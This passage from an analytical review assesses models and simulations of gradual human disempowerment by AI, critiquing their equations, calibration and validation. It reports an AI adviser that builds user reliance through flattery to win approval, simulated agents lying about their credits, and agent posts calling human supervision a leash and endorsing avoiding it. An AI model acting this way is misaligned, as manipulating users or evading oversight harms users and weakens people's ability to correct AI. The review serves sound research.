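The equations also contain no terms for the mitigations, so a reader can't tell why a register buys seven or ten extra years.

### Where the irreversibility comes from

Sahoo chose both rates after reading other research and did not estimate them from data on governments' capacity. Sahoo calls this calibration but did not adjust the model to match any data.

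Some of Sahoo's sources don't support the claims they are cited for. For example, Sahoo cites a psychology article titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" as evidence that complex skills decline by 10–20% a month. Sahoo also converts monthly losses to yearly ones inconsistently, turning 5–20% a month into 8–12% a year in one paragraph and 10–20% a month into 60–95% a year in the next. The second conversion is roughly right, since losing 10% a month for a year leaves 28% of the original skill.

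More accurate rates would change the dates, but the irreversibility comes from the form of the equation, which multiplies capacity by at most 1, so capacity can never rise. A government that stopped delegating, hired experts and used them every day would only keep the capacity it had. Even a government that always used its experts and delegated only 5% of its decisions would lose 0.4% of its capacity a year, and its capacity would eventually approach zero. Sahoo claims that governments with enough initial capacity can keep delegation under control, but under this equation that could be true only if they stopped delegating altogether. The equation also can't produce the recovery that the paper reports for a full redesign.

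Sahoo's sensitivity analysis doesn't address this, because none of its three scenarios allows people to relearn anything. The point of no return comes at 40–50 years with lower rates and at 8–12 with higher rates, and Sahoo considers it robust because it appears in all three scenarios.

If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, a government losing capacity at the full 17% rate would settle at about 23% of its original capacity instead of approaching zero. If it later stopped delegating and used its experts again, it would be back above 50% in nine years.

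Sahoo does suggest that recovery might fail because human experts would have to compete for money with better and cheaper AI. This is plausible, and a modeller could represent it with a training rate that falls as AI improves. The result would then depend on how fast the rate fell, which researchers could try to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that dependence on AI, or even a temporary loss of control, does not establish that control would be lost permanently. Anyone who claims a permanent loss has to show separately that people could not regain their influence.

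Sahoo also checks the theory against US federal spending. Spending classed as prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo describes these sums as about 86% and 52% of total federal spending, but that can't be right, because the federal budget was about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages are presumably shares of prevention and crisis spending combined.

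The check would be weak even with the right percentages, because spending is not the same as capacity, AGI was not making the decisions, and ordinary budget cuts could have had the same effect. Sahoo compares only the direction of a trend, whereas the Lowell modellers at least compared their model's output with the town's population.

### A model in which people can relearn

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, wrote a better equation for the loss of skill:

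dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human capability and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI. Both range from 0 to 1. The first term represents learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already know something, and the second represents forgetting. In another equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating.

If AI is even slightly less capable than a fully skilled person, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep their skills and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose their skills. Park and colleagues then simulated populations with random variation. People's average capability stayed above 0.80 when AI's capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when AI's capability reached 0.85 and to 0.16 when it reached 0.90.

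They fitted the skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet adoption as a measure of delegation. The fit was good (R² = 0.946). This calibrates the skill equation against real data but doesn't test the threshold of about 0.85, because the fit used neither AI capability nor the delegation equation. Internet adoption is also a crude measure of how often children let a machine do their mathematics, and school closures during the pandemic may have affected the 2022 scores.

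The average score across OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, fell by 5.6%, less than the model predicted. Park and colleagues also treat this as support for the model, arguing that tools like calculators are in its safe region. Excusing an error after seeing it weakens the test, as it did with the energy model Sterman defended.

They also describe recovery from zero skill as extremely slow, on a timescale of 1/(0.01α), or 1,000 years if the learning rate α is 0.1 a year. But learning speeds up as skill returns, so at that rate the equation takes people from zero to half of full capability in about 46 years if they stop delegating completely. The loss would still be serious, but people could partly recover from it within a human lifetime.

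*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) also derives its threshold from an equation for capability, whereas Sahoo adds a threshold without deriving it. Both models are about skill rather than political influence, and a population could lose a skill such as arithmetic and still be able to vote out its government.

Park and colleagues do make a testable prediction. They estimate AI's capability from four tests, including medical and legal exams, and put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in 2025. By this measure AI has already passed the threshold, so unaided skills should fall sharply in professions that use it heavily. If they don't, either the equation or the use of exam scores to measure AI's capability is wrong.

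### Inequality, regulation and lobbying

Moosavihaghighi's 2025 model of the US economy, in *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, uses standard system dynamics. In the model, companies that invest in AI become more productive and richer, and then invest more. Automation puts people out of work, and inequality makes retraining harder to get. Taxes and training programmes counteract these loops.

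In the simulation, the spread of cheap AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek raises US unemployment to 6.5% and the Gini coefficient for income to 0.52 by 2035. With higher taxes on AI, retraining and employment quotas, the figures are 4.8% and 0.42. In the data Moosavihaghighi cites, the Gini coefficient took 24 years to rise from 0.411 to 0.447. Inequality therefore grows more than four times as fast as before in the forecast without these policies, and the policies would have to reverse its rise to reach 0.42.

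The modeller also decides when the government adopts these policies. We learn little about gradual disempowerment from forecasting a tax's effects if the government may no longer want to pass it. The wage-gap simulation of Chinese workers had the same limitation, since the researchers introduced a subsidy without modelling whether the government would choose to.

Two less formal models include the political response. In one from 2026, a team of volunteers studied what it would take to pause AI. Its clearest result comes from a small version with two quantities, AI's capability and society's ability to limit it. Suppose capability grows each year by 20% of the gap between them. If society's ability to limit AI grows by 30% of the gap, the gap shrinks by 10% a year and capability levels off. If that ability grows by only 10% of the gap, the gap widens by 10% a year and capability grows exponentially.

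The builders set most quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 and revised the model's logic when its results seemed implausible to them. These revisions give the model some face validity, but the builders had not yet tested how sensitive the results were to the settings. They found the model useful mainly because it forced them to state their assumptions, which is a reasonable use for it.

The other model, posted on an internet forum, makes bolder claims. It puts the end of the period in which society can intervene at around 2027, and the date when AI companies reach 60% of its measure of power between 2031 and 2041. Unemployment raises public awareness after a delay of 1.5 years, and policy follows after another 2.5. Lobbying then weakens the policy:

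effective policy = strength of the laws × (1 − share cancelled by lobbying)

If laws are at half strength and lobbying cancels 90% of their effect, only 5% remains. The model uses real lobbying figures, including a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's spending in one year, but we can't tell from a rise in spending how many laws it will defeat. The modeller also chose the 60% threshold and expects the dates to be wrong by perhaps three to five years, so the window could already have closed or could stay open into the 2030s.

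### An adviser that makes people rely on it

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studied a much smaller system: one person and an AI that can only give advice. The person can always ignore it, so the arrangement seems safe. The model follows ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice:

ε next round = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η measures how strongly the AI's message encourages reliance, for example through flattery. If each message closes 3% of the remaining distance to complete reliance and 1% of existing reliance fades, the person ends up following the advice 75% of the time. Reliance fades away if the AI stops encouraging it. In this equation, unlike Sahoo's, people can regain what they have lost.

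In Oberman's example, reliance doesn't fade during a session, and the AI's only goal is approval. It can give the most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that builds reliance. The worse answer earns 0.1 points less approval now. It also raises reliance by 0.01, which leads the user to give 0.01 points more approval in every later round. Each round of delay reduces the value of a point by 5%.

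| Length of session | Cost of one reliance-building answer at the start | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 16 rounds | 0.100 | 0.102 |

The AI's best strategy is therefore never to build reliance in 15-round sessions, but to build it in 16-round ones. In an unlimited session, it would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time. The AI's goal is the same whatever the session length, so a company could create the problem just by giving a harmless adviser a longer memory.

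Checking individual messages wouldn't reliably prevent this, because an AI can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Oberman proves that resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and that capping its influence limits how much control the person can lose in future. Neither measure undoes the consequences of advice the person has already followed.

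The proofs hold only if their assumptions are true. The most important assumption is that people approve more of an adviser they already rely on, which a company could check in its own records. The guarantees also apply to only one relationship. Oberman acknowledges that people would have to set and enforce any cap across a whole society, and those people may be relying on AI too. The model also leaves out the loss of skill, which is the main subject of Park and colleagues' model.

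### The Urban Dynamics questions again

The table compares the six models on two of the questions that *Urban Dynamics* raised.

| Subject | Source of the numbers | Assumption behind the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Government capacity | Rates chosen from other research | Lost capacity never returns |
| Human skill | Test scores and studies of skill loss | People with little skill learn very slowly |
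| US jobs and inequality | US statistics from 2000 to 2024 | AI profits pay for more AI |
| Pausing AI | The builders' judgement | Regulation may grow faster or slower than AI |
| Power of AI companies | Trends in AI and lobbying | Lobbying cancels most new laws |
| Advice | An invented example | Reliance increases approval |

None of the six has correctly forecast how a new policy would affect people's influence. Park and colleagues come closest to testing an intervention. They set one forgetting rate using results from students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 and scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. In the same experiment, students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline, as the model would predict. This is a fair qualitative check, but most teachers would probably have predicted the same result. The model also forecasts that doing 20% of tasks without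 AI would preserve far more skill than the simulation's baseline. This more specific forecast has not yet been tested in a trial.

The model boundaries are a bigger problem than the missing trials. Sahoo's equations include no voters, courts or trade unions that could force a government to stop delegating. Forrester's model also included few ways for the city to respond to decline, but a sceptical reader could at least compare it with real cities.

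### Does everybody lose influence, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the hypothesis, argues that if wages disappeared, income would still go to the people who own the machines, and AI could invest it for them. They could spend the money on culture that serves them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

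On this view, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment reduce to two more familiar dangers: misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people intend, and a world in which a few people hold nearly all the power. By the notes' estimate, everyone losing influence even though AI is technically aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

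Defenders of the hypothesis reply that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. People who live entirely on investments have no wages from which to rebuild their savings if they lose them. People can also keep formal ownership of something after losing control over it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King has no say in how the government spends the money. An AI might similarly serve a ministry or a company faithfully without serving the person nominally in charge of it.

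British kings are an awkward example, though, because they did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II fled the country. If that is the precedent, open conflict is more likely than a slow loss that nobody notices.

Whether a few owners keep their influence makes little difference to most people, but it matters for the models because Sahoo's C treats human capacity as a single stock. If ten people have 100 units of influence each and 990 have none, the total is the same as if 1,000 people have one unit each. A model of gradual disempowerment needs at least two stocks, one for the people who control AI and one for everyone else.

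The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once it is better understood, possibly with AI's help. This is a good argument if people notice the problem while they can still act. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will, because wages may be rising and each step may look sensible. The answer depends on whether people lose influence faster than they react, which neither side has measured.

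Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the same objection as a sociologist. He argues that gradual scenarios specify their social mechanisms poorly and include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they leave out the conflict and organised resistance that have accompanied other technologies. People may react to what they expect AI to do, so the upheaval could begin before the technology arrives.

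The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss elections, strikes, regulation and revolt but expect AI to weaken all of them. They say much less about a counteracting loop, in which resistance grows as people lose more. The two informal political models include such a loop, and their results depend on its strength.

A modeller could try to estimate that strength from past laws. The European Union, for example, adopted its data protection regulation in 2016, four years after proposing it. But Lucas's critique applies here too. The people who pressed for past laws were also workers and taxpayers whom their governments needed, and the hypothesis is about what happens when governments no longer need them.

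## Whether simulated agents could reveal an unexpected loss of human influence

The feedback models of gradual disempowerment contain only the loops that somebody thought to include. Simulations with language-model agents might produce one that nobody had considered. As of December 2026, however, no published simulation appears to have used such agents to test whether people lose influence to AI. Two projects come fairly close, one simulating towns inhabited entirely by AI systems and the other simulating people who take advice from an AI.

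### Five towns without people

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. In four of the towns, all ten agents used the same language model, and the fifth had a mixture of models. The towns otherwise started out with the same jobs (such as engineer or conflict mediator) and the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception.

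The agents have memories, diaries and more than 120 tools, which are the actions the program allows. Some tools work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. Proposals can change the rules, share out resources or punish somebody, and they pass if 70% of the votes favour them. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or the town votes to remove it.

| Language model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes per 100 actions | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
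|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | Moderate turnout, real disagreement | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 4.6 | A few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | None | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | About 1.4 | Highest turnout, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

The differences are large, but each row describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and report that the broad outcome was consistent. If "several" means three, a town that survives half the time would still have the same outcome in all three runs a quarter of the time. The runs support the conclusion that changing the language model can completely change a simulated society. They can't support a ranking of the models, as Akkil and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the models were also the companies' cheaper versions.

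The 98% approval in the Claude town is also less remarkable than it looks, because the ten voters were copies of one model and were therefore likely to vote alike.

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Grok agents committed 4.6 crimes per 100 actions among themselves but only 0.4 in the mixed town, while Claude agents went from none to 0.04, which was three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Grok's drop is much larger, but the explanation is weak. They credit the influence of a "low-violation majority" in the mixed town, but elsewhere they say the same town had a "high-violation majority". Two of the mixed town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 crimes and the third committed three, so agents with the same model and the same neighbours could behave very differently.

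The Claude town had no violent crime or theft, but its agents lied. In 18 cases, an agent announced that it had run out of credits and asked others for some when the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. Grok's town had four such cases, but it lasted at most four days, so the rate per agent may have been similar.

These agents stand for AI systems, whereas the agents in Smallville or Dewberry Hollow stand for people. That removes one validation problem, because a language model playing an AI agent doesn't have to behave like a nurse or a pharmacist. It also means that these agents' towns contain no human influence to lose. At most, the towns show how institutions might work once AI systems run them, and only if those systems would behave in real institutions as they do in the simulation.

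A study of human influence should not rely on votes, as an episode in the mixed town shows. The agents voted to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for the arrival, and two of them published a welcome letter. Anyone counting successful proposals would have wrongly concluded that these agents could create new ones.

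### A hundred people and one adviser

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), the agents do represent people. The simulation used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model. Each of 100 agents had an opinion on a contested question, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In every round, the agents consulted an AI authority that they believed to be an expert, then updated their opinions. The authority had no expertise and just sent back a summary of all the agents' opinions.

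On all four questions the group tried, opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale. In one case, the average moved from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to about 0.9.

Qiu and colleagues explain this as double counting. People treat the adviser's answer as fresh evidence, although it is partly made of what they said in the previous round. Their accompanying equations follow how much confidence a belief carries. When a belief goes from the AI to everyone and back again, this confidence is multiplied by

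(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the product of these three numbers is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence can correct it, and the group becomes certain of something false. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1, so a small increase in either weight would make the group settle on a false belief.

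The equations therefore contain the loop without any language model. The agents show that it can also work through ordinary sentences, but the prompt tells each agent how far to trust the authority, so the modellers set the most important quantity themselves. The agents' opinions could also have converged because the agents tend to be agreeable. Running the same town with an adviser that ignores the residents' opinions would show how much of the convergence comes from the loop.

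Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in 837,989 real conversations with OpenAI's models, a check that few simulation studies make. Over a year, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when new versions of the models arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant effect. More similar opinions also don't necessarily mean that people are losing influence, because a public that agrees can still force a government to listen.

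### A reversal that personas would miss

An invented example shows what kind of result these simulations would have to find. Suppose AI assistance immediately raises people's effective influence by 20%, because they can write better objections and find the right official to send them to. Since the AI now does most of the work, the skill behind their influence then falls by 3% a year from disuse. If their influence without AI is 1, their influence after t years is

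1.2 × 0.97^t

The result depends heavily on the rate of decay.

| Years | Skill falls 3% a year | Skill falls 1% a year | Skill doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.20 |

At 3% decay, people have less influence from year six onward than they had at the start. At 1%, this takes about 18 years, and without decay it never happens. Anyone who studied only the first five years would conclude that the AI had empowered people in all three cases.

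A simulation built only from personas would reach the conclusion in the last column. Suppose one agent is a tenants' representative who has argued with the council for 20 years. Her prompt is the same in year ten as in year one, and the language model writes equally good letters for her whether or not she has practised. If her memories record that an AI has written everything for a decade, the language model may have her complain of being rusty. But that complaint would come from how people write about being out of practice, and nobody could rely on it to distinguish a decline of 1% from one of 3%.

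The modeller can add skill decay by hand. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) does this in a simulation where agents learn much less from a task when AI helps, and where skills also atrophy at a separate rate. The loss of skill is then an assumption of the simulation, so it can't count as a finding. The rate is also difficult to choose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which people who used AI became less vigilant and lost skills they would need to supervise it, but these findings don't provide a yearly rate for a whole population.

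Even so, an assumed decay can have consequences its author didn't expect. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study a system much like the one in *The enrichment paradox*, in which people delegate more when AI outperforms them. Their equations are

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

θ is the person's skill, θₐ is the AI's, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates, all between 0 and 1. In the first equation, Δ sets how strongly delegation erodes skill. The second compares the errors that the person and the AI make, and κ sets how quickly the person reacts to the difference.

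Under the paper's default settings (Δ = 2, κ = 3), two people with a skill of 0.4 can end up with opposite outcomes when they use an AI with a skill of 0.5. If one starts by delegating 10% of the work, she gets enough practice to overtake the AI, then delegates less and less and becomes fully skilled. The other starts at 30% and also improves at first, but only to about 0.43. Because the AI is still better, he delegates more and more and eventually loses the skill altogether.

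If the share of delegation is fixed, the same equations lead everyone to a single level of skill, whatever they started with. The split comes from letting people respond to results. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a better AI widens the range of starting points from which people lose their skill. They offer the model as a description of possible patterns and don't claim that its numbers match real people. But it shows that two simple responses can produce a reversal, and that a few lines of mathematics can be enough to find it.

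The invented example also treats skill and influence as the same thing, though they often differ. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill without losing any say in where to go. Declining skill matters for influence when people need the skill to notice a problem or act on it.

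### What agents might find

A language-model agent can read a rule and find its own way around it, whereas an equation contains only the workarounds its modeller supplies. Nobody scripted the false claims of poverty in the Claude town, and an observer who counted only punches, thefts and fires would have missed them. In a simulated ministry, officials who must approve every AI decision might likewise find that they can finish on time only by approving decisions unread. The law would still require their approval, but they would no longer be exercising any judgement.

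Agents can also persuade one another in words. Oberman's model of an AI adviser reduces flattery to a single number, but with language models, one agent can write flattery and another can respond to it. This matters if people give up influence because somebody talks them into it.

Such a simulation can use real AI systems in the role of AI systems, which would be a strong reason to use language models even if they imitated people badly. Researchers have begun to study how AI agents treat humans. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) uses a simulation to test whether agents favour their own group and whether this changes when they are told their counterparts are human. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) examines an open social network for AI agents, where some posts describe human supervision as a leash and a security vulnerability. In one discussion, the replies endorsed building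 agent systems that don't depend on human attention. A modeller writing equations about taxes and votes might never think to include AI systems encouraging one another to avoid supervision.

These posts show what agents write, though, and a simulation would have to show that agents act on it. The posts' language may also come straight from fiction and online argument about AI. Nobody knows yet how people would lose influence to AI, so models can't have learned the answer from their training text, but they could have learned plenty of confident stories about it. Sahoo, for example, describes a future in which elections continue but representatives only ratify what algorithms recommend. A model trained on such text could reproduce that future because it recognises the plot, and the audits of language-model simulations suggest that agents often recognise what an experiment is about.

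Researchers could test whether a simulated loss of human influence depends on stories about AI by changing the labels. They could run the simulation once with a "superintelligent AI" advising the government and once with a "foreign consultancy" that has exactly the same abilities, speed and cost. If people lose influence only in the first run, the word "AI" is probably the main cause. If they lose it in both, the result would not depend on stories about machines, though it might still come from stories about consultants.

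The model boundary is harder to deal with, because simulated people can't lose a means of influence that the modeller left out. *Emergence World* lets agents widen the boundary by writing new tools and putting them to a vote. Across all five towns, they added two tools, both of little use. Agents may therefore not invent institutions even when they are allowed to, so the modeller still has to decide which ones exist at the start.

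The timescale is also a problem, because gradual disempowerment might take decades. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) concludes that simulating how individuals change over the years remains unsolved, partly because language models handle sequences of events poorly. Differences may be obvious within a week in a simulated town that runs for 15 days, but a 1% annual fall in human influence could easily be hidden by the variation between runs.

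There is also no completed case to calibrate against. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered a partial precedent in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly failed to share in the huge new source of wealth that followed. The comparison is useful because their formal advantages did not protect them. But the people who gained were human, depended on human workers, and could be taxed or voted out. Researchers who reproduced the aristocracy's decline in a simulation would still have to show that its mechanism applies to AI, and a modern language model would already have been trained on accounts of that decline.

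### Rerunning the past with a model that hasn't seen it

To get around that last difficulty, Duvenaud suggested training a language model only on text written before a certain date and testing its forecasts on what came next. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers and patents. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text from 1700 to 1913.

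Leakage inflates ordinary models' test scores. In *FinForesight* (2026), which tests financial forecasts, models scored higher on dates before the end of their training data than on later dates in 25 of 27 comparisons. Testing them only on later dates leaves a short period. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that this period is shrinking as companies train models on more recent text, and that success over a few months may not carry over to longer forecasts. A model whose training text ends in 1913 or 1930 can be tested on roughly a century of later events.

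Keeping that century out of the training text is difficult. Scanned books can carry later introductions, library stamps or the wrong date. When prompted for the US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. It also has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a second world war as unlikely. So neither a right nor a wrong forecast proves whether the answer was in the training text.

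Luo and colleagues took more precautions. They removed library stamps and publishers' details, and when they trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions, they allowed only answers made of words from an old source passage and a short list of common words. They measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, while a modern model showed little change over time. This suggests that the cutoff largely works. But an unfamiliar word such as "television" also lowers a sentence's probability, and an average over thousands of events can't rule out that the training text included the outcome of one particular policy.

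The models are also still weak. The table gives their scores on a test of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | Training text ends | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43% |
| talkie | 1930 | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 77% |

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model used in Smallville. They still have trouble training such a model to converse without teaching it modern habits. They used Claude to judge the answers of their model, talkie, during training, and an earlier version answered in bulleted lists. Simulated members of a 1930 household might therefore be as eager to please as a modern chatbot.

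Old text has its own bias toward people who wrote books. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books held by Harvard's library, and the people who lost the most influence in the past, such as servants or hand-loom weavers, wrote few of those books. Their reactions matter most in a study of disempowerment, but the model would have to infer those reactions largely from what others wrote about them.

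A good test would use policies whose long-run effects surprised people. For a 1913 model, an obvious candidate is national Prohibition in the United States, which lasted from 1920 to 1933 and is widely thought to have strengthened organised crime. The test would also need to include policies that worked roughly as intended and use balanced accuracy for scoring, as in *GPS-BENCH*, so that a model couldn't do well by predicting disaster every time. The test would be hard, because even modern models have had serious trouble with counterintuitive policy results.

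Forrester's own claims would suit this kind of test especially well. A model whose training data ended in the late 1960s could simulate a city that demolishes its cheap housing, and researchers could compare the result with places that did so. Copyright is an obstacle to training such a model. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States. *DatedGPT* (2026), for example, presents twelve models with later cutoffs, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. These models are small, but they could be tested on policies whose later effects researchers have measured in randomised trials.

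Passing these tests would show that a simulation can anticipate surprises in societies that depend on people. That would be much better evidence than any disempowerment model has now, but it would not show whether the same responses would occur once societies no longer depended on people.

### An index and a million conversations

Instead of testing simulations on the past, modellers could record what is happening now and forecast what comes next. In the same interview, Duvenaud mentioned a Gradual Disempowerment Index, an initiative to define and track how much control people are losing. The index does not appear to have been published. It would give modellers a defined measure to predict, so that a simulation run in 2027 could be scored in 2032.

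The simulation's designers would have to choose carefully how to measure human influence. Wages would be a poor measure, as Kulveit and colleagues' model shows. So would the number of decisions that people formally approve, which could stay high even if nobody read the decisions. A better measure might be how often people who challenge an AI decision get it changed, although this could mislead if those who expect to lose stop challenging decisions.

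Missing data can distort an index too. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, an exploratory index of how AI could weaken democracy, leaves out any indicator that has no data for a country. Suppose a country scores 0.2 for risk to its courts and 0.8 for surveillance, which average to 0.5 with equal weights. If the government stops publishing surveillance data, the country's risk score falls to 0.2. An index of disempowerment would be most likely to have such gaps where people had lost the power to demand the data.

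The most direct data so far come from *Who's in Charge?*, which Duvenaud also co-wrote. Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. Examples include the chatbot confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy, and writing all of a user's romantic messages and specifying how many hours to wait before replying.

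Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software. Some users later wrote that they regretted sending a message the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

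In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. People may have started trusting the chatbot with more personal matters. Alternatively, a larger share of the ratings may have come from vulnerable users as the chatbot made fewer ordinary mistakes.

The ratings are also relevant to Oberman's model, which assumes that people approve more of an adviser they rely on. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, but those in which people showed signs of having acted against their own values received less. This fits the assumption as long as users don't notice the harm. The study doesn't fully test the assumption, because it looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow one person's reliance over time.

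The classifications are also rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made them, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

These figures also don't measure gradual disempowerment itself, since someone who sends a regrettable message can still vote, strike and keep a job. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link through work. In their account, if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI shapes what those teams value, the economy could drift away from what people want before AI has replaced anyone, though no one has yet measured such a drift.

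Usage data could show whether simulated people respond to an AI adviser as real people do. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots. Researchers outside the companies could use a browser extension that changes the chatbot's answers for half of a group of volunteers. The chatbot might write finished messages for one half to send and ask the other half what they want to say. After six months, the researchers could compare how well the two halves write and make decisions without help. A simulation of the same volunteers, completed before the trial, would have to predict the difference.
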